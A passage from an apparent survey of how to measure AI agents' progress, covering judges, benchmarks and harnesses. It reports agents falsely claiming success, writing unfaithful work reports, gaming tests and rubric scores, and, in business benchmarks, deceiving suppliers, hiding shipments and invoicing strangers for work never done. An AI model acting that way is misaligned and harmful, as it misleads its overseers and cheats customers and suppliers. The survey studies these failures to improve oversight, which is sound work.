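| 6 | Added a quotation from a named customer | 91 | −6 |

The agent's claims were correct for the first three cycles, while it was fixing the page's big faults. After that it made the kind of changes that web marketing guides recommend, and each one made the page slightly worse. The agent's own record lists six improvements in a row. Someone who spot-checked only the first three cycles would have had good reason to trust its claims about the last three.

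A harness with access to the sign-up count could have gone back to the version with 104 sign-ups. Across the three runs with this gate, average sign-ups fell from a peak of 95.0 to 76.7 at the end. Restoring the best version in each run would have closed half of the gap to the runs gated by measured sign-ups, but identifying that version requires the count.

The sign-up count also has to affect which changes stay on the site. In an early version of the experiment, rejected changes stayed on the site, and the three gates ended with similar results.

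### Lack of information or lack of skill?

Park and Choi argue that the stronger model failed because it lacked information, and that an even better judge would fail too. To test this, they gave the agent a second task in which anyone could check success by reading the files. The site had to meet five requirements: a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. All the gates had this list of requirements.

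On this task, the stronger model accepted all the changes that met another requirement and no others. Accepting whatever the agent claimed still failed, and half the changes accepted that way achieved nothing.

The result fits their explanation, but the second task was also much easier, because checking a page against five requirements takes less skill than predicting how people will react to it. The useless changes in the second task were mostly cosmetic edits made after the page already met all five requirements, whereas the bad changes accepted in the first task did damage. A closer comparison would have kept the first task and told the judge how much weight the simulator gave to each feature. If the judge's errors had then disappeared, missing information would have been the only plausible cause.

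Another possibility is that the sign-up gate did well because the agent could have learned what worked from its feedback, which showed the new count and how much it had changed. Park and Choi ran three more runs in which the agent saw only whether the gate had accepted its change. These ended with 122, 104 and 104 sign-ups, an average of 110.0, against 113.0 with full feedback. Most of the benefit apparently came from rejecting bad changes, though three runs can't rule out a modest effect of the numbers. A harness can therefore withhold the numbers, as with hidden tests, and lose little of the benefit.

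### Objections to the experiment

The zero in the sign-up gate's row follows from the gate's rule. The gate accepts a change only when the count rises, so it can't accept one that lowers the count, and the count can't end below its peak. Park and Choi acknowledge this. Their findings are how often the other two gates were wrong and how high the counts went.

The final counts are not very reliable. The three runs with full feedback from the sign-up gate ended at 130, 117 and 92 sign-ups, and the lowest beat the run in the table above, which had no outside check, by only one. Each run also produced its own changes, so the gates evaluated different ones. Showing the stronger model all 54 changes afterward would have been an easy way to get a better estimate of its error rate.

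Park and Choi also changed their definition of a mirage after registering their plans. The draft registration counted a mirage only when an accepted change left sign-ups exactly the same. By that definition, all three gates had a mirage rate of zero, because every bad change they accepted had lowered sign-ups. The new definition, which also counts losses, is more sensible, and they report results under both. But because they chose it after registering and never completed the step that would have frozen the plan, the experiment is best read as exploratory.

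The biggest weakness is that the simulated visitors respond to page weight and text length but not to the text's meaning. A customer testimonial can't persuade them and only makes the page longer and heavier. The judge was applying knowledge about real people to visitors who don't behave like them. If the simulator had rewarded testimonials, the agent's last three changes might have counted as progress.

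Park and Choi reply that real visitors surprise experts too. They cite research by Ron Kohavi and colleagues on large-scale web experiments, in which around two-thirds of ideas that experts found plausible failed to improve the measure or made it worse. This finding supports the direction of the result, but the rates, 44 percent and 37.5 percent, depend on weights that Park and Choi chose, and they don't claim otherwise.

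### The missing email check

In one run, the agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address. Sign-ups rose by 7. The stronger model, acting as judge, rejected the change because it would only inflate the number of unverified sign-ups. This rejection counted as a mistake in the experiment.

On a real site, the judge's point would have been valid. Without confirmation, people can mistype their address, invent one or sign up a stranger, which raises the count but may not benefit the business. The agent had no access to the count, but it could still game the measure by changing the site in a way its task allowed.

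Two of the judge's other supposed mistakes may also have been correct decisions. It rejected rewrites that raised the count by 15 and 16 on the grounds that they had broken links on the page, though its evidence was only circumstantial. The simulator's four features don't include whether the links work, so an unusable page might still have scored well. If the judge was right about the links, it made fewer mistakes than the table shows.

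Counting only confirmed accounts would have dealt with the email problem, and counting people who still use the service a month later would be better still. Until such a count is available, it makes sense to use the sign-up count to decide whether a change helped, and a judge to look for ways the count might be misleading.

### Delay, noise and outside causes

The simulator gave results immediately and without noise, but sign-ups from real visitors are delayed and noisy. A person who sees the page today may sign up next week, while an agent can finish another change in minutes. If the agent doesn't wait, later sign-ups will come from people who saw different versions of the page.

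Sign-ups rise and fall for reasons unrelated to the page, such as a holiday, a newspaper article or a new advertising campaign. The usual remedy is an A/B test, which randomly assigns visitors to the old or new version during the same period. Outside events then affect both versions about equally.

Chance still affects the result of an A/B test. Suppose 4 percent of visitors sign up, and a change would raise this to 4.4 percent. With 1,000 visitors for each version, the old page should get about 40 sign-ups and the new one about 44, but luck typically moves each number by about six. A gate that accepts the new page whenever it gets more sign-ups would accept this improvement only about 65 percent of the time. It would also accept an equally large drop, from 4 percent to 3.6, about 30 percent of the time.

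Those rates are close to those of Park and Choi's stronger model, which accepted 63 percent of improvements and 40 percent of the other changes. The comparison is rough because many of the effects in their experiment were larger. Still, a noisy real-world measure can be about as unreliable as a model's judgment made without real-world data.

A standard formula gives the number of visitors that each version needs:

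n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two sign-up rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. For 4 and 4.4 percent:

n = 7.84 × (0.0384 + 0.0421) / 0.000016 ≈ 39,400

So the test needs about 79,000 visitors in all. On a site with 1,000 visitors a day, testing one small change would take 79 days. A change that doubled the rate to 8 percent would need only about 550 visitors for each version, or just over a day of traffic. In the run above, the second change roughly doubled sign-ups, so a test on a real site could have confirmed it quickly. The small losses that followed might have gone unnoticed for months.

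A stricter measure, such as counting only people who confirm their address, takes longer to show an improvement. If only half of the people who sign up confirm, detecting the same one-tenth improvement takes about twice as many visitors. If an agent tests 100 changes that have no effect, two or three would pass this test as improvements by chance.

An agent on a small site is therefore better off testing a few large changes than many small ones. While a test waits for enough visitors, the harness can still run quick checks that don't need them, such as whether the links work and whether the form accepts an address.

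### Money as the measure

For an agent that runs a business, the bank balance is an obvious measure. It covers costs as well as income, which a count of sales doesn't. When Anthropic put Claude in charge of an office shop, Anthropic employees talked the model into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, so each of those sales lowered the balance.

The best-known test of this kind uses a simulated vending machine. The original *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents can keep doing simple work sensibly over a long period, and found that their performance often deteriorated. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and runs the machine for a simulated year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. The score is the money in its account on the last day.

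In late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports in *Vending-Bench 2* that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times the leading average.

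The balance leaves out the cost of running the agent. A simulated year costs $810 in model fees with Astra and $104 with Sol. Subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead from about $1,090 to about $380.

An agent can also increase the balance in ways no owner should want. Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the reduced prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds and wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments. In a real business, some of this would eventually cost money through lost suppliers, angry customers or lawsuits, but those costs may come long after the balance has gone up.

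#### A falling balance can be a good sign

During the year, the balance is a poor guide to how the business is doing. An agent that spends $300 on drinks has $300 less in the bank, though it may have made a good purchase. Adding the value of unsold stock would correct for that, but money spent on growth is harder to account for.

In *CEO-Bench* (2026), where agents run a larger simulated company, the best run with Claude Fable 5 started with $1 million and was down to about $626,000 by day 30 after spending on development, new customers and capacity. It finished with $12.6 million. A gate that rejected every fall in the balance would have blocked the spending that paid off, and a stall rule that allowed only a few weeks without improvement would have stopped the run in its first month.

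Even the year-end balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. *AutoVend* (2026), another vending benchmark, makes this point about final results and describes evaluations that trace gains and losses to particular actions. An owner needs something like this to tell a bad strategy from bad luck.

Simulated businesses have a further problem if the agent recognizes them. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (新智元, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th on Vending-Bench 2. The model remembered the paper about the test and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices. Its low score may reflect its suspicions as much as its ability to run a shop.

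#### Real businesses

Andon Labs has since tried the same measure with real customers. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000 and that they opened on November 30. All 15 lost money:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
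| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra ranked first without selling anything, mainly because it spent little on advertising. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three. Fable found products that strangers would pay for, which seems closer to the goal of a working business, but it paid too much to reach the buyers. Its businesses converted 1.7 percent of advertising clicks into purchases, so its 11 sales came from roughly 650 clicks. That is far too little data to tell whether a small change to one of its pages helped.

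Over 77 hours, the balance mostly measured how little each agent had spent. A longer trial would give the advertising time to bring in revenue, and comparing each agent with one that does nothing would at least show when an agent could have ranked as well by doing nothing.

The amount an agent invoices is a much worse measure. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each had $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they sent 2,797 spam emails. One agent, running on Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had never done. The seven businesses invoiced $12,431 in total but had no revenue, and Bottleneck Labs canceled the invoices.

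## Progress judged from the agent's own record

A business's bank balance takes weeks to become informative, and many tasks never produce a numerical measure of progress. But every run leaves a transcript, which a model can read in seconds. In the sign-up experiment, a transcript judge did little better than guessing. That was a hard case because nothing in the record showed how visitors would react, and other records contain much better evidence.

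### The case for reading the transcript

A transcript judge doesn't need a test suite, a reference compiler or visitors. The same model can check a refund in one conversation and a flight booking in the next, and switching to a better model takes little new engineering. A judge can also detect progress that a count misses, such as the agent locating the fault in session 4 of the invented run.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) applies this idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A model goes through the whole run, sometimes hundreds of steps, and marks which subgoal each step was aimed at and whether the step brought the agent closer to it.

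The best evidence for such judges comes from *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). The paper's judge, the Universal Verifier, assesses agents that use websites. It writes its criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them more weight than the agent's claims.

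On 106 runs, the judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. It accepted 8 percent of the runs that people had marked as failures, and only 1 percent in a second set of 140 runs. After reading the judge's reasoning, people changed about one in six of their verdicts, nearly always because it had found a failure they had missed. However, it rejected almost a third of the successful runs, so a harness that waited for its approval would often keep an agent working on a finished task.

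A stronger model alone didn't produce these results. Rosset and colleagues also ran an older judge on the same model as their own judge. On the second set, the older judge's false acceptances fell from 45 to 10 percent, but its false rejections rose from 24 to 44 percent. They attribute their judge's advantage mainly to how it handles screenshots.

A screenshot in the agent's record is much better evidence than the agent's description of the page, because the website produced the screenshot. Judges do worse when the record leaves out the relevant state. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that read the exact state of each application agreed with people on 113 of 120 tasks. A model judge agreed on 95, partly because it saw only a small part of the terminal's output. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that rejected successful runs because the change,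 such as a deleted database entry, never appeared on the screen.

A judge can also compare an agent's final report with the rest of its transcript. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from real programming sessions. In 37 percent, at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond it. In a separate set of cases, one agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place, so the request it was supposed to update hadn't changed.

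GPT-6 Astra caught 60 percent of unfaithful claims when Yang and colleagues simply asked it to find them, and 87 percent when they gave it a procedure built around common kinds of misreporting. With the procedure, 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. This is strong evidence that a model can check a report against a transcript. But the correct answers came from people reading the same records, so the result doesn't show whether the transcript contains everything that matters.

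### False success in two benchmarks

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims with the state of a database. A "false success" is a run in which the agent claims to have finished but the database shows that it hasn't.

In the first benchmark, tau2-bench, agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a phone company. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models. The agents failed in 1,730 runs, and in 616 of these (36 percent) the agent told the customer in its last message that the job was done. In one, the agent confirmed a $686 refund that the database had no record of.

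The rate of false claims ranged from 13 percent of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was close to half for the airline and the shop but only 3 percent for the phone company, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. That may have discouraged false claims, but Advani had only one such setting and doesn't treat the difference as proof.

In the second benchmark, AppWorld, agents write code to complete tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping apps. At the end, they record "success" or "fail" in a database, and automatic tests check what they did. Advani used two agent designs that sometimes recorded "fail", running on older models such as GPT-4o. These agents recorded "success" 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those entries were false.

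A claim of success is much more likely to be true when it comes from an agent that usually succeeds. On tau2-bench, the agents completed 82 percent of their runs, so most of their claims were true.

#### How well the judges did

Advani tested whether GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini could tell false successes from real ones on tau2-bench. Advani gave each model five prompts. One showed the full transcript, another removed the agent's closing message, a third added a checklist, a fourth kept only the customer's requests and the tool output, and the last asked for a turn-by-turn review.

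The score, called AUROC, measures how well a judge ranks runs. It is the probability that the judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect judge gives 1.

The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. In a further test, Advani gave three of the judges the benchmark's task description, including the list of correct actions, and the best score was 0.63. The judges therefore had most of the information they needed but didn't use it well.

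On AppWorld, the best score was only 0.54, but this is weak evidence that the judges were poor. They saw 200 failed runs, made up of 100 false successes and 100 honest failures, in which the agent had recorded "fail". A judge that correctly called every run a failure would have had no reason to rate one group higher than the other, so it would also have scored about 0.5.

The tau2-bench result is a fairer criticism of transcript judges, though it may not apply to current ones. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and the general instructions allowed only a one-line verdict. The short format can't fully explain the judges' poor performance, however, because DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which reason before they answer, did no better than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

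#### Why confident closing words mislead

Three of the judges rated runs with confident endings 0.27 to 0.36 points less likely to have failed, on a scale from 0 to 1, than runs in which the agent admitted a problem. They had some reason to do so, because an admission of failure is usually true. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with their records and found nothing to contradict any of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. All nine unsupported reports claimed completion.

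An agent's confident final message is weak evidence that it completed the task. An agent that mistakenly treats a refund as issued will tell the customer that the refund is on its way, just as an agent that did issue it would. To tell them apart, a judge has to notice that an action is missing or slightly wrong, perhaps many messages earlier.

Removing the agent's closing message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 0.58 to 0.64 and GPT-4o's from 0.49 to 0.52, while DeepSeek-R1's fell slightly. These small changes suggest that the judges were swayed by the agent's summary but also had trouble following the work itself.

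Training could make the problem worse. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model learned to predict what an agent's tools would return. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a model judge without making the predictions more accurate. An agent that needs a transcript judge's approval has a similar incentive to write reassuring messages.

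#### Simple text classifiers

Advani also trained classifiers that learn which words and word pairs are typical of false successes. The classifiers scored between 0.83 and 0.85 on tau2-bench tasks they hadn't seen in training. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better than the simplest classifier. One classifier took about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for a model judge.

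The classifiers didn't carry over well to new settings. When the simplest one was trained on airline conversations and tested on shop conversations, or the reverse, its average score was only 0.70. Adding 100 labeled examples of each kind from the new setting raised it to 0.83. Advani couldn't test the tau2-bench classifiers on AppWorld because they take conversations as input, while the AppWorld classifiers take lists of program calls.

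The AppWorld classifiers scored as high as 0.95, but their task was easier and less useful. Among failed runs, they separated false successes, which the agent recorded as "success", from honest failures, which it recorded as "fail". Anyone who already knows that a run failed can do this by reading that record.

In Advani's most striking comparison, a classifier did better than the best judge, but the reported percentages greatly exaggerate the gap. When each method flagged 10 percent of runs, the classifier caught 72 percent of the false successes and the judge caught 13 percent. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7 percent of the runs the classifier checked but nearly half of those the judge checked. If 47 of 100 runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags ten runs can catch only 21 percent of them.

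### Why judges did better in EvilGenie

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld got much better results from model judges in their benchmark EvilGenie. Agents solved difficult programming-contest problems in a folder that also held the tests and the script that ran them, so they could easily store the expected answers or edit the tests. A judge read the problem and the finished code and decided whether the agent had gamed the tests.

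On problems with sound tests, GPT-4.1 made no known errors and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. Hidden tests added little. Three of Claude Code's solutions passed all of them with shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem, and a few genuine solutions failed a hidden test because they were too slow or missed an unusual case.

The evidence for the judges is limited. Only 12 of the 308 solutions used to compare them involved gaming, and the published percentages imply that only about four of those were on problems with sound tests. People reviewed the solutions flagged by at least one automatic method but only spot-checked the rest, so some gaming may have gone undetected.

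Still, several differences probably explain why these judges did better than Advani's:

- **The evidence was in front of them.** A stored answer is visible in the code. A missing refund is visible only to someone who knows which action should have appeared.
- **They didn't read the agent's account.** The agent couldn't reassure them with a confident message. The reviewing agents in the Bun port had the same advantage.
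- **They had less to read.** A contest solution is usually a short program, while a customer-service run can involve many messages and tool calls.
- **They could reason in writing.** The prompt asked them to analyze the code before giving a verdict.

The judges looked for gaming, not mistakes. On the problems with sound tests, about 21 percent of Codex's solutions and 35 percent of Claude Code's involved no gaming but were wrong, which only the tests revealed. Replacing the tests with these judges would show whether the agent had cheated, but not whether the program worked.

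Larger programs may be harder for such judges too. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld point out that judges in ImpossibleBench did substantially worse on changes to real software projects than on contest problems.

### LoopArena's reporter and controller

A harness has to decide what the agent should do next, so it needs more from a judge than a final verdict. *LoopArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models decide the next step during long programming tasks.

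The harness has three roles. The Worker writes code and runs commands. When it finishes an assignment, a Reporter reads a copy of its conversation and summarizes the work, the evidence and the remaining problems. A Controller reads the summary and decides whether the Worker should continue with a new assignment, verify something, or stop. When the Controller decides the Worker should stop, the harness runs the task's own tests.

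The researchers tried six models as Controller on 80 full tasks, with three runs of each task. The Worker was always Qwen3.7-Plus. For comparison, they let the Worker run without a Controller, and tried a fixed message that repeated the goal after each round until the Worker declared it complete.

| What guides the Worker | Runs that passed | Estimated cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5% | $2.61 |
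| A fixed message repeating the goal | 31.3% | $9.47 |
| GLM 5.2 | 24.2% | $11.97 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 28.3% | $32.66 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33.8% | $11.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8% | $20.63 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 34.2% | $12.69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.3% | $34.68 |

The fixed message provided a good part of the benefit and required no reading. With GPT-5.5 as the Controller, 87 of 240 runs passed, compared with 75 with the fixed message, which had about a quarter of the cost. All of GPT-5.5's advantage came from one of the three collections of tasks, where 16 runs passed with it and 3 with the fixed message. The fixed message did slightly better on the other two collections combined. GLM 5.2 did worse than no Controller, partly because many of its replies reached the length limit before giving an instruction.

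In a separate test, the Controllers had to choose the best next instruction from four options. The researchers had already carried out all four, so they knew which one worked best. GPT-5.5 chose correctly 62 percent of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 88 percent on one collection of tasks to 27 percent on another, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing.

#### What the Controller knows

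Most of the Controller's evidence reaches it through the agent. The Reporter uses the same model as the Worker and can open files, but it can't run code or tests. Its summary is therefore an account by one copy of the model of what another copy did, and such accounts can pass errors along. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic has acknowledged this problem in Claude Opus 5, which can repeat claims from the agents working under it without checking them.

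Wang and colleagues take sensible precautions. The Reporter has to cite the Worker's actions, and the harness gives the Controller the full text of each cited action, including the tool's output. According to the instructions, the Worker's words show only what it said or intended, while a tool's output is direct evidence about that command. The instructions also include a warning that one command in a chain can hide another's failure.

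Even so, the Worker chose which commands to run, and the Reporter chose which results to cite. If the Worker tested only one of five features, the Controller may see nothing but passing tests.

The option to verify partly solves this, because a Controller that notices the gap can request the other four tests instead of guessing. The same Worker still runs them, so the check isn't independent. Only the final tests are outside the agents' control, and the Controller never sees their results.

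A harness could improve on this by running a fixed set of tests after every round and adding the results to the Controller's summary. The Controller would then have a reliable score, and could use the transcript to work out why it had stopped improving.

### What run length and position can predict

A method that detects failed runs can score well without analyzing what the agent did. If failing agents usually take 40 steps and successful ones take 20, counting steps will identify many of the failures.

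*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested such shortcuts on 660 customer-service runs, of which only 64 had succeeded. Ranking the runs by transcript length gave an AUROC of 0.64, and ranking them by number of steps gave 0.72. Detectors based on repeated actions and similar drafts reached 0.67 at best, worse than counting steps. A model judge labeled 99 percent of the runs failures, and its confidence ranked them no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.43.

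The length of a run isn't a reliable sign of failure in every setting. Failed airline runs were usually longer than successful ones, but failed shop runs were slightly shorter. Naagarajan and Streif therefore calculate the baseline separately for each setting.

The shortcut works even better when the task is to name the step where a run went wrong. In three sets of failed runs, always naming the last step was correct 67, 88 and 96 percent of the time. The paper's own method, which reads the model's internal activity, was correct 31, 53 and 12 percent of the time on the same sets. A GPT-4o judge that read the transcripts also did worse than always naming the last step.

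Many agents gave up before finishing, so no single action had ruined the task, and the researchers labeled the point where the agent stopped. In a larger set of 596 failures, replaying the runs confirmed a decisive mistake in only 11 percent. On failures with a confirmed mistake, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

A fair test therefore compares each method with the best rule that ignores the content. When the task is to name a step, Naagarajan and Streif try three such rules, which always choose the first, middle or last step. They pick the best rule on half of the runs, measure its accuracy on the other half, and subtract that from the method's accuracy. A method that is right 31 percent of the time scores −36 points if the rule is right 67 percent of the time.

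Advani's classifiers need such a comparison too. The phone company accounted for 44 percent of the real successes on tau2-bench but only about 2 percent of the false ones. A rule that simply treated phone-company conversations as real successes would score about 0.71, by Advani's counts. The classifiers score higher, at 0.83 to 0.85, but part of that may come from recognizing the setting. Their score of about 0.70 between the airline and the shop, where this shortcut doesn't work, fits that explanation.

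Even a detector that beats the baseline can raise mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif's best single signal scored 0.79. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and a detector using this signal is set to flag 10 percent of the successful runs. By their figures, it would catch about 32 failures and raise 95 false alarms. They recommend using such a detector to choose which runs a person reviews first, not to replace human review.

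Estimates of progress during a run need a baseline as well. In a successful run, the agent generally gets closer to the goal with each step, so an estimate that rises 2 percent at every step could look accurate without using the transcript. A better test is whether the estimates differ between successful and stalled runs at the same step. Ma and colleagues' comparison of successful and failed runs comes close to this test.

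## App design and essays, which have no ready measure

A test suite can check a compiler, and visitors' behavior can show whether a sign-up page works. An essay has no such check, and a request like "build a music program" doesn't define what counts as finished. Anyone who wants to measure an agent's progress on such a task has to devise a measure first.

### Turning a request into 200 features

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) describes a harness for building a web application over many sessions, each starting with no memory of the last. Without the harness, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to attempt the whole application at once and run out of context partway through. Later in a project, a new session would see that much of the application already worked and declare it finished.

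The harness handles this by having the first session define "done". For a copy of the claude.ai chat site, it expanded the request into a file listing more than 200 features. Each entry has a description, steps for checking the feature and a "passes" field that starts as false. One entry requires the New Chat button to create a fresh conversation, and its five steps start with opening the main page and end with finding the conversation in the sidebar.

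Every later session follows the same routine:

1. The agent reads the progress notes, the project's history and the feature list.
2. It starts the application and checks that the basics still work, such as sending a message and getting a reply.
3. It builds the most important unfinished feature, and only that one.
4. It tests the feature and, if it works, changes "passes" to true.
5. It saves the code and writes a summary for the next session.

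The number of failing features then starts above 200 and should reach 0. But this count is invented, and the model that does the work also wrote the list it's based on. The features aren't equally hard, so finishing 150 of 200 doesn't mean three-quarters of the work is done.

The agent marks its own features as passing. Its instructions allow it to change only the "passes" field and forbid it to remove or edit tests, but nothing enforces this. The agent often marked features as done without testing them properly. It would run a few checks on the code or the server and miss that the feature didn't work for a user. Giving it an automated browser helped a lot, but the browser tool couldn't show it pop-up alerts, and features that relied on them had more bugs.

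The tutorial site WalkingLabs recommends a stricter arrangement, in which the agent can only request a check, and the harness runs it and changes the status. That makes the count much more trustworthy, as long as a program can run the check. The count would still include a finished feature that breaks later, unless the harness also reruns the old checks.

Anthropic reports large improvements from this design but gives no completion rates, bug rates or costs, as the software company ZenML points out in *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development*. According to the documentation of *autonomous coding*, a package that uses the same two-part design, each session takes an estimated 5 to 15 minutes. At one feature per session, 200 features would take about 17 to 50 hours.

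### An evaluator that uses the application

In 2026, the Anthropic engineer whose harness builds whole applications divided the work among three agents. A planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full description of the product. It leaves out technical details, because a mistake in them would affect all the later work. A builder then works through the description in stages. An evaluator opens the running application in a browser and clicks through it as a user would.

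Before each stage, the builder proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree. For one stage, a level editor for a game, they settled on 27 criteria. After the stage, the evaluator grades the product's depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade is below its minimum, the stage fails and the builder gets a report of what went wrong.

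The engineer gave this harness and a single agent the same request, for a program that makes retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible, but in play mode the characters didn't respond to the keyboard. The harness produced a game that he could play. According to AI Engineer's *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (2026), a write-up of a talk by two Anthropic employees, the harness run took about six hours and cost about $200, more than 20 times as much as the single agent's run.

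Each was run only once, and the planner had also expanded the request into 16 features, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator. But an evaluator that tries to play a game will notice if it ignores the keyboard.

#### Where it was too lenient

The first versions of the evaluator were poor testers. They tested superficially, and the engineer saw them find real problems, reason that the problems were minor and approve the work. He read the evaluator's logs for verdicts he disagreed with and changed its instructions to correct them, which took several rounds before its grading seemed reasonable to him. Even then it missed bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly, and in the finished game he got stuck behind a wall that his character couldn't jump over.

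His second example was a music production program, which took about four hours and cost $124. This run used the later version of the harness, which evaluates only after the build. The evaluator praised the program but found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline. In the next round, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

However, the evaluator couldn't hear the music, so it could check that the program set a tempo and added a melody, but not whether the melody was good. The people who listened thought the application was well developed but the music was poor.

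#### Grading taste

The engineer had first tried the method on web page design, with four criteria: overall design, originality, technical craft and usability. He gave the first two more weight because Claude already did well on the others, and he calibrated the evaluator with scored examples so that its scores would match his taste. Each run had 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours.

The scores generally rose and then leveled off, but he regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one. The builder had the criteria too, so they were instructions as well as a measure. When the criteria included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality", the pages began to resemble each other.

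A plateau in the scores isn't always a good reason to stop. In one run, the builder's ninth version of a page for a fictional Dutch museum was dark, polished and predictable. In the tenth round, the builder discarded it and made a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. If the scores had already leveled off, a rule that stops a run after a few rounds without improvement would have ended this one before its most original idea.

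### Essays that score higher without getting better

Essays are a simpler test of a written rubric, because people can grade them independently of the model. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) started with 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. One copy of a model graded an essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and a second copy rewrote it. This loop ran for five rounds. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under four settings that varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see, which gave 92 sequences of essays per model.

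They then hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to grade the essays by the same rubric. Three of them graded each version. No grader saw two versions from the same sequence, so the graders couldn't give a version credit for being later.

With GPT-3.5, the model's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round and ended well below them. People agreed that the grammar and punctuation kept improving, but they saw depth, detail and style either stop improving after the first rewrite or decline in the last few.

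One published sequence shows how this can happen. In the essay, a student describes learning to lead a choral-speaking team and ends with a joke about reaching the top three. The grader's feedback repeatedly called for more reflection, so the rewriter added general statements about leadership after the joke, and later deleted the joke. Over the same rounds, the grader raised the style score from 5 to 9. In one round, the rewriter returned the essay unchanged, but the grader lowered the detail score from 9 to 7.

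The inflated scores seem to have come more from the shared history than from using a model as grader. Another GPT-3.5 grader, which saw each essay alone, gave scores similar to the human ones. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the grader and the rewriter could see different numbers of earlier rounds. A harness can therefore get a less inflated score by sending each version to a fresh grader. Some harnesses instead let the grader see the history. *MaRGen* (Koshkin, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a harness for writing market reports in which the reviewing model sees all its previous reviews and the writer's replies to them.

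GPT-4's grades were also too high, but the human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem.

### Later tests with human readers

*Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) to Explore Better Explanations* (Yamaguchi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found a similar decline in farming advice. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote recommendations for rice growers from an analysis of 28 fields, then revised them ten times. Twelve crop scientists graded all 11 versions. Their average score rose by about a third by the third or fourth revision, but ended lower than it had started. The advice became more specific at first, but it also grew longer and began to include economic reasoning that the data didn't support.

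Fourteen model judges scored the same versions 1.4 to 2.3 points too high, but ranked them in much the same order as the scientists (correlations of 0.58 to 0.90). Their scores also peaked at about the same point. This result is more hopeful for model judges than Pan's, though it comes from a single series of revisions.

People can also prefer the text such a loop produces. In *APRES*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let models revise machine-learning papers for up to 120 rounds and kept the version with the highest rubric score. The models could change the text but not the tables. Researchers and engineers then compared 364 revised papers with the originals without knowing which was which. Three people judged each pair, and the majority chose the revision in 79 percent of the pairs.

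This is good evidence that revision helped, but not that the agent was still making progress late in the run. The readers compared only the original and final versions, so they would have given much the same answers if nearly all the improvement had come in the first five rounds. The result is therefore compatible with a peak or a plateau like the one the crop scientists saw. The readers might also have missed places where a smoother sentence had changed a technical claim, a risk the paper acknowledges.

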